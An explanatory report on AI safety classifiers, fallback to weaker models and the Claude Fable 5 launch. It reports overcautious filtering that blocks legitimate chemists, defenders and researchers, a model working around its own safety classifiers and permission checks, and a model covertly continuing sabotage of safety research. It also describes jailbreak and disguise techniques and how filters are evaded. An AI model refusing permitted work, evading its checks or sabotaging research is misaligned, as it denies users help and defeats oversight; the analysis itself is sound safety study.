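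How far the trade-off can shrink depends on whether a user needs the dangerous detail. A student who asks generally how a type of malware survives a restart can get a safe and complete answer. A defender who has to remove that malware from a running machine may need the exact steps, which could also help someone writing it. Campbell and colleagues did not test any model with safe-completion training, so their study cannot show whether such defenders now get more help. Judging the answer also does little against phishing, since a deceptive email could score as both helpful and safe.

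## Classifiers around the model: thresholds, false positives and safety margins

A developer who does not want to rely on the model's own refusals can add a safety classifier. The classifier performs a single task, so developers can correct its mistakes without retraining the main model. It still has to distinguish between requests that look alike. Because it covers all of a product's traffic, even a very low false positive rate affects many people.

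### From a written list to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method behind Anthropic's current classifiers. The method starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. Under the constitution for chemical weapons, the classifier blocks questions about acquiring, producing or spreading the most tightly restricted agents, and allows questions about household cleaners, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work. It also allows questions about counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals, because it screens only for chemical weapons and leaves other crimes to other safeguards.

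A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for the entries on both lists. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns from harmful requests in unusual forms as well as plain ones. The researchers also add ordinary harmless text.

Including examples from the allowed list also improved the classifier's performance against jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can't reliably recognize harmless chemistry gives much of it high scores, so developers have to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, which lets more attacks through.

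Sharma and colleagues also got better results when they built the classifier from a model that had received no safety training. A safety-trained model probably applies a broader definition of harm than the classifier is meant to use, for example by treating every discussion of explosives as dangerous. Refusal training that makes a chatbot over-refuse can therefore also cause false positives in a classifier built from that chatbot.

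Their system used an input classifier and an output classifier. While the model wrote its answer, the output classifier estimated after each token the probability that the complete answer would turn out harmful. If p₁ is the estimate after the first token and p_T the estimate after the last, the score that counts is

s = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T)

because the product stops the answer as soon as any estimate exceeds the threshold, t. By then the user has already seen the beginning. In a test with 10,000 attacks, harmful material reached the user before the block in 1.17% of cases.

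Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values, one for each classifier, and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they accepted an increase in refusals of at most 0.5 percentage points in multi-turn conversations and a false positive rate of up to 5% on single questions. Those limits are a judgement about how much inconvenience users should bear, and they cannot be derived from the training data.

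### What the 2025 classifiers cost

Anthropic designed an early classifier prototype almost entirely to avoid missing harmful content. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in a field. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.

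The focus on universal jailbreaks rests on the argument that a novice needs correct help at every step of a long technical process. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, a novice succeeds at a step 95% of the time with full details and 50% of the time with partial ones. If the safeguards let full details through at 60% of steps and partial details at the rest, the chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% with full details throughout to about 7%. A classifier that lets full details through at most steps could therefore still prevent most attempts from succeeding, provided the steps are independent and the novice cannot recover from a bad answer by asking again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real novices probably could recover from some bad answers.

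The improved version was far less obstructive, refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, these figures are for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons, while the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the prototype, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38% also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

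An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are blocked most. The model itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. At that rate, the classifiers would block about one question a day from a chemist who asks thirty. The false positive rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions written to test experts, compared with 1.5% on an easier exam. The people most likely to need a capable model for chemistry are therefore the most likely to be blocked by mistake, much like the student defenders whose security questions looked like attacks. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, which suggests that developers can avoid some of them by using more computing power.

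Refusal training made little difference on a sample of the prompts written by the human attackers. A model without it gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and the refusal-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many attackers had reworded the questions until they were no longer very harmful, so the sample is weak evidence about blunt requests, which refusal training handles better.

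### Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

The two classifiers of 2025 checked the question and the answer separately. Because the output classifier never saw the question, attackers could get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own. They could also scatter a request through harmless material so that the input classifier did not recognise it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run.

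A two-stage cascade reduced the computation required. The first stage uses little computation and checks every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Because a first-stage alarm leads only to a closer check, developers can set the first-stage threshold very low without annoying users.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the main model's own internal activity:

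p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers inside the model at a given token, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The model has already computed a to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. A single odd token could trigger the probe, so Cunningham and colleagues train it on averages over 16 tokens. Suppose a raw score above 0 counts as harmful, and one harmless token scores 10 while the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The average is (10 − 30) / 16 = −1.25, so the answer continues.

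The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second-stage classifier, which uses more compute. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious bypass is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

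| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is the clearest result, but the drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design already had a rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. They also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so refusals may not have fallen as much for scientists as they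 did on average.

The gain in robustness is plausible, but the evidence for it is only a few bypasses. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four serious bypasses, so finding only one could partly be luck. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the test questions between them. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that another group will fail.

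### Why most alarms are false

The harmful requests these classifiers look for may make up less than 0.05% of all requests, so even a refusal rate that low can consist mostly of false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

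In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Catching all ten harmful requests instead of 9.5 would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Halving f to 0.05% would raise it to 1.9% and spare 500 users a wrongful block, but 98 out of 100 alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, almost half of the original classifier's alarms would be correct. A classifier's precision can therefore be much higher on a test set full of attacks than in use.

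This assumes a better classifier, because halving f by raising the threshold would also lower the catch rate. The 95% also applies only to a fixed set of requests, while a determined attacker can keep rewriting one request until it gets through.

A provider's response to an alarm should depend on this arithmetic. Sending one request to a weaker model does limited harm if the alarm is false, but closing accounts after a single alarm would punish about a hundred innocent people for every guilty one. Waiting for several alarms from the same account is only of limited help, because a toxicologist's ordinary work can set off the classifier every day.

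### The wide margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made an unusually large trade of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 came with classifiers that blocked requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model, would answer most blocked requests.

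A safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block so that fewer harmful ones pass. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic had acknowledged in the launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". The day after the release, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question alone triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Within days the same question got a normal answer.

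Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past some of its cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

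Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the bypass justified the government's response. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including competitors' models, found the same software flaws, and that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, thought the government's response "way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But Anthropic, which had shown her the report, had an obvious interest in the answer. The government gave no specific details of its concern in the order.

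If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass got only as far as the safety margin. The margin exists so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. But a wider margin blocks more harmless material, which creates more ways to bypass the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Each of these bypasses can look to outsiders like a failure of the safeguards, so the number of known jailbreaks is a poor measure of risk when the margin is wide.

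Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed grading jailbreaks by what they allow. The draft criteria are how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack using it would need, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work.

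Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The company says it does so in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase, so outsiders cannot weigh the added false positives against the 99% block rate. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

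Such a change hurts users like the engineer with the login bug, because her request concerns a security flaw in ordinary code.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic was even more restrictive with biology at first, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. It knew this would also hurt legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifier improved. Because of the broad block, people who wanted Fable 5 to write software or analyse contracts got it sooner.

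Developers can change what a classifier flags without simply raising its threshold, as Anthropic did in its update of 7 August. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data from the revised version and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The classifier now lets through most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

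This is good evidence that the first classifier blocked far more than it needed to, but weaker evidence of a better trade-off, because Anthropic gives no miss rate for either version. It says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful material and on dual-use research. An 85% cut is also easier to achieve when the original classifier blocks nearly everything.

The remaining blocks affect professionals. Fable 5 still does not answer most requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for drug development. More precise wording in a constitution can only partly fix this, because some legitimate tasks include dangerous ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash, and producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects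 against. Anthropic is therefore turning to separate access for life scientists whose work it has checked.

Cybersecurity had changed less by September 2026. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5 or Fable*, a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1, tells users to expect high rates of switching to a weaker model for cybersecurity work. It lists biology among the areas where false positives are lowest. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a customer's bug report could trigger a block even if the engineer's own words were harmless. If a biology classifier blocks a request before the answer begins, Anthropic still charges for the request, even if the block is a false positive, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards harder.

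### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

Better constitutions and larger classifiers reduce both kinds of error, but filters that run much faster than the model cannot guarantee safety in general. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They showed that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless requests, there is some language model, and some source of harmful requests to it, such that no such filter can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

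The theorem assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model, cannot fully inspect the model's workings while in use, and lets harmless requests through. The proof also relies on an assumption from cryptography that certain calculations take a fixed amount of time, which no shortcut can reduce.

The gap in computing power between filter and model is realistic. Anthropic uses a first stage that needs little compute because running a model-sized filter on all traffic costs too much. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, a company could use the filter as its product, and would then have to work out how to align it.

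The theorem shows only that some models have requests that their filters cannot recognise. It does not establish that Claude or any other existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial to cryptographers have later led to real thefts. That is a reason for caution about guarantees, but it gives no estimate of how often a real filter will fail.

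Attackers who disguise a request to get it past a classifier can currently end up with a much worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

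A linear probe also fits the theorem's assumptions poorly, because it reads the model's internal activations and so uses the model's own computation. This may explain part of a probe's value, though it doesn't make the probe reliable. The model must do much of the work of interpreting a disguised request in order to answer it, and a probe can use that work. A small outside classifier has to interpret the request itself.

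Ball and colleagues proved that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it has more computing time than the model. The result applies only to harms that neither the model nor the filter can check directly. Their example is a complicated business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The result has little bearing on plain instructions for making a weapon, because a reader with the right knowledge can see the danger in the text.

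These are limits on computation. In the theorem about requests, the text contains evidence of harm, but extracting it takes too long. Phishing requests pose a different problem because their text doesn't contain that evidence.

The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that a filter alone cannot guarantee safety if its designers know nothing about the model behind it. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, so that a weaker judge outside a capable model can never align it. Even without a guarantee, a filter may still stop nearly all the attacks that people actually try. To promise more than a measured success rate, a developer also needs evidence about the model, in particular that it refuses at least some of the harmful requests the filter misses and does not help users hide requests from the filter.

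The second condition matters a great deal to the proof. If a model helps malicious users by sharing a secret with them, Ball and colleagues can prove the same impossibility for much more powerful filters. Nothing published about Claude resembles this. But Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even these rare cases mean that a developer cannot simply assume a model will not work around its own safeguards.

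## Fallback to a weaker model and its effects on trust and independent testing

For most requests that a classifier flags, Anthropic chose fallback over having Fable 5 refuse. Fallback sends the request to a less capable model. The engineer with the login bug would then get an answer, but from a model she hadn't chosen, and in some products she might never notice the change. Testers have a similar problem, because a score for Fable 5 may partly reflect another model's answers.

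### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists four subjects that can trigger the new classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier models (the most capable ones). By September 2026, Anthropic had moved biology and chemistry requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5, while requests about attack techniques still went to Opus 4.8. The Opus models have their own safety systems, which can block a user a second time.

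In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Even then, it may switch to Opus again, because the request that set off the classifier remains in the conversation and may set it off again. Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can reword the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

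When a classifier blocks a request sent through Fable 5's application programming interface (API), the API by default returns a refusal that names the classifier. Developers can write code to retry the request on another model, or ask Anthropic to rerun it on Opus automatically. Without either option, the refusal comes back with status code 200, which normally means a web request succeeded, so software that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as a finished answer.

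Whether users see a notice also depends on who built the app. Cursor is a code editor that offers Fable 5 among other models. According to a reply on its support forum, in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, the editor kept showing Fable 5 after a switch, even one partway through a response, and users could find out only from their usage or billing records.

### What fallback saves, and what it costs in a long task

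Fallback reduces the loss from each false positive. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth 10 to a user if it comes from Fable 5, 7 if it comes from Opus and nothing if the model refuses. The user then loses 10 from a false positive under refusal and 3 under fallback, so a provider could block about three times as many harmless requests for the same total loss. These numbers are invented, but they help explain why Anthropic was willing to set such a wide safety margin. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, added that users should compare Fable 5 with the model they would otherwise have had. Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos 5, so the practical alternative was Opus for every request.

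Fallback works as a safety measure only if the weaker model is safe enough to handle requests that the stronger one may not answer. Anthropic ran about 440 automated investigations in which another model tried to get Fable 5 to help with misuse, with the classifiers and fallback switched on. More than half of the conversations fell back to Opus, and the combined system seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. The investigating model was a version of Opus 4.8 and could take only 50 actions per attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against a patient human attacker.

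A switch does more damage when an agent is halfway through a task. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 programming tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts a classifier intervened and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus working alone. If the interrupted attempts had been typical, and if Opus had done as well on them as it does when it starts a task itself, the expected score would have been

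0.791 × 88 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Taking over another model's half-finished work may itself hurt performance, or the classifiers may more often interrupt the tasks on which Fable 5 has the largest lead. The difference could also be due to chance, since Mythos 5's score comes from only 445 attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of Mythos 5, so the loss seems small in programming work that looks less like hacking.

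When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra, the user loses time but keeps the stronger model. With Anthropic's default, the work continues on a weaker model, and an engineer who comes back an hour later may find that it wrote the second half of her login system.

### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

At launch, Fable 5 was to answer requests about frontier model development itself instead of falling back to a weaker model, but less well than it could and without telling the user. The original wording of the system card, reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), named three possible methods: changing the prompt before it reached the model; applying steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training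 a small number of weights. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures accompanied by signs of distress, and that the released version no longer caused those signs of distress.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and an automatic restriction would affect the people most willing to break those terms.

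Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the launch announcement, it separately put visible fallbacks at under 5% of sessions. That figure counts sessions rather than traffic, so a session with hundreds of requests counts as affected even if only one falls back. Both figures are Anthropic's own estimates, and the revised system card no longer includes the 0.03%.

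Researchers objected within hours of the release on Tuesday 9 June. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced late on Wednesday evening that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on 11 June.

### Why a hidden safeguard can be narrower

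Anthropic explained its original choice of a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It also said that a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

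Announcing fallbacks does make probing easier. Suppose an attacker writes 20 versions of a forbidden request, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the product announces every fallback, the attacker knows at once which versions worked. If it silently weakens answers instead, all 20 appear to come from Fable 5 at full strength, and he must test them to find any that did. A provider that shows its decisions therefore needs a lower pass rate for each version. The quickest way to get one is to lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false positives.

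However, secrecy protects less against the people Anthropic had in mind. A company that trains large models can measure whether its training code runs well, and Anthropic had said publicly in the system card that such code might be deliberately poor.

A hidden safeguard also prevents anyone outside the company from checking its false positive rate, because users get no notices to count. Yet the main argument for hiding this safeguard was that it produced very few false positives. Mowshowitz observed that many users assumed the true rate was far above 0.03%. He agreed with Anthropic about probing but thought that secrecy did more harm overall. He argued that having people wonder whether the model is holding back on 3% of requests is much worse than openly switching to Opus on 0.3%. His percentages are guesses, but users would have had reason for suspicion whenever the model gave a strange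 answer about machine learning, even if it had only made an ordinary mistake.

The visible safeguard may not have needed a wide margin for long. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a spokesperson's warning in June that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By September Anthropic listed frontier model development among the areas with its lowest false positive rates, though it gave no figures. It described the restricted tasks as a narrow set, such as designing chips for machine learning or building systems that spread training over many computers. The low false positive rate fits Anthropic's explanation that a good visible safeguard takes time. If that explanation is right, the company hid the safeguard largely to avoid delaying the release.

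### Is silent degradation a form of misalignment?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the sharpest criticism in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted the visible classifiers for hacking and biology as frustrating but consistent, but he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He worried that the practice might lead, for example, to a model that quietly manipulates a workplace because it classifies the work as unsafe. He stressed that Anthropic had not engaged in such manipulation.

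Whether the charge holds depends on whether the model is judged by the developer's intentions or the user's. The model would have behaved as Anthropic intended, but the user would have been worse off than with a refusal. After a refusal she could ask someone else, but she might use a weakened answer in her work because it looks complete.

Anthropic's own risk assessment supports the critics. One danger it assesses in the system card is that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. With the hidden safeguard, Anthropic would have deliberately caused something close to this. The safeguard would also have made sabotage by the model itself harder to detect, although Anthropic wants people to notice and report it. A developer whose Claude-written training code performed badly could not have known whether the model had made a mistake, had sabotaged the work on its own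 initiative or had been weakened under Anthropic's policy.

Mowshowitz replies that every AI company already suppresses some of its models' outputs in ways users cannot see. Ordinary training does this, steering models away from certain subjects without announcing it. But this is a weak defence of the safeguard, because the original text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully" to these requests, when the intervention was meant to make the help worse.

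The episode also damaged trust in the safeguards that Anthropic had disclosed. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour, according to Goldman. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research. The restriction would make sense either for protecting a commercial lead or for slowing a dangerous race, so outsiders could not infer the motive from the policy. Visible fallback doesn't reveal the motive either. Lambert praised the quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

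### Scoring a product that contains two models

Independent evaluators had only a few days to test the public version of Fable 5 before Anthropic suspended it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 did not answer itself.

Let q be the share of questions that the classifiers block, a the accuracy of Fable 5 on the questions it answers, and b the accuracy of Opus on the blocked ones. The possible scores are

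with fallback: (1 − q)a + qb

with refusals counted as failures: (1 − q)a

on answered questions only: a

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, published the first two. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The difference, qb, is 37.6%, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the questions. If both models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, q would be about 40% and a about 93%. The low score therefore measures what a developer gets from the API without setting up a fallback, not how good Fable 5 is at science. On the broader Vals Index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

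The score with fallback reflects what people get in Anthropic's apps, so it is the most useful figure for a typical customer. But it counts Opus's answers as Fable 5's. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, scored Fable 5 this way and ranked it first, with Opus answering roughly 8% of the tasks. Most of those tasks were science questions, so the overall ranking is a poor guide for chemists.

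Fallback affected about 35% of the long agent tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Its evaluators had to search the logs for the switches, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded them separately from the answers. The evaluators then compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone. It passed 22.8% of these, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate for the Fable 5 run was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. (The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since a 35% share of diverted tasks would give an overall rate of about 21%.) Comparing models on tasks without fallback comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself, provided that every model is scored on the same tasks. However, it leaves out the subjects that the classifiers cover, where the model's abilities matter most for safety.

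ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because of another safeguard. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. The company promised not to train on the data, but ARC Prize was unwilling to share secret questions whose value depends on nobody else having them.

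*Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that the safeguards have made direct measurement of Fable 5's abilities impossible, because Anthropic gave some invited outside testers access to the underlying model. Most evaluators, though, can test only what the classifiers let through at the time. If refusals are counted as failures, a new GPQA run after the August update to the biology classifier would probably give a much higher score, even with no change to the model.

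### Safeguards that obstruct safety research

Safety researchers often need a model to do things that look suspicious, such as writing attacks to test a defence. Before the release of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked several Claude models to help with safety research. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 never refused completely and partially refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7.

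These figures are for the model without Fable 5's extra classifiers, so they reflect training. Anthropic's own test, which included Fable 5, used single requests for help with code that had a clear safety purpose. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5 but less often than any older model tested. A test of single requests cannot show how often a classifier would interrupt a research project that runs for hours. A researcher whose work fell back to Opus 4.8 would also be using a model that partially refused about twice as often in the institute's tests.

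A model that rarely refuses can still be an unreliable research assistant. The institute also placed each model in the middle of a task in which an AI agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of the two Opus models. Where the earlier steps included written reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning did not match its output in 69% of these continuations, which the institute treats as a sign of covert behaviour. Covert sabotage is harder for a researcher to notice than a partial refusal, where it is clear that something is missing. However, the set-up is artificial, and Mythos 5 did not sabotage any research when the institute let it work from the beginning.

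For the same reason, hidden degradation is a particular problem for experiments. A safety researcher might train a series of models to study how deception develops, using code much like a frontier developer's. If a safeguard had quietly made that code worse, the researcher could have mistaken the damage for a finding about deception. Nobody has reported that this happened to a safety project in the day and a half before Anthropic changed course, but a hidden safeguard would have left little evidence. Under the current rules, the researcher may still lose access to Fable 5 for part of the work, but Anthropic's own apps will show a notice when this happens, so the researcher can record which model wrote which code.

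## Several safeguards together: shared failures and accumulating false positives

Fallback deals with the requests that a classifier flags. Developers rely on the product's other safeguards to catch harmful requests that the classifier misses. Engineers call this use of several imperfect safeguards defence in depth. It works poorly when the safeguards all miss the same harmful requests. Harmless requests also have to get past every safeguard.

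### The argument for layers

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth. They calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, the chance of all ten failing is 10%, the same as with one technique.

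Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no single technical safeguard reliably prevents harmful behaviour in all contexts, so defence in depth "may be needed", for example a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitors. They add that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), recommended independent and overlapping layers, but warned that they were unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

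Anthropic is more confident about Fable 5. It says no single safeguard is perfect, but that refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns together make the model "very difficult to misuse". How difficult depends on how often these safeguards fail together, and Anthropic gives no figure for this.

### Two safeguards with shared failures

Suppose two safeguards each miss a share p of attacks. The share that both miss is

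p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the safeguards always miss the same attacks. One way to picture a correlation of 0.5 is that the second safeguard copies the first one's decision on half of all attacks and decides independently on the rest.

For harmless requests, a block by either safeguard is enough to stop the user. If each has a false positive rate f, the pair blocks

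2f − [f² + ρf(1 − f)]

The table uses p = 10% and f = 1%, with the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation between errors | Attacks that both miss | Harmless requests that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

When two safeguards' errors have a correlation of 0.5, attackers get through 5.5 times as often as they would if the errors were independent, but the safeguards wrongly block only a quarter fewer requests. Independent safeguards rarely miss the same attack, so even a moderate overlap can raise that small rate several times over. Their false positives nearly add up, and even a complete overlap would only halve the total.

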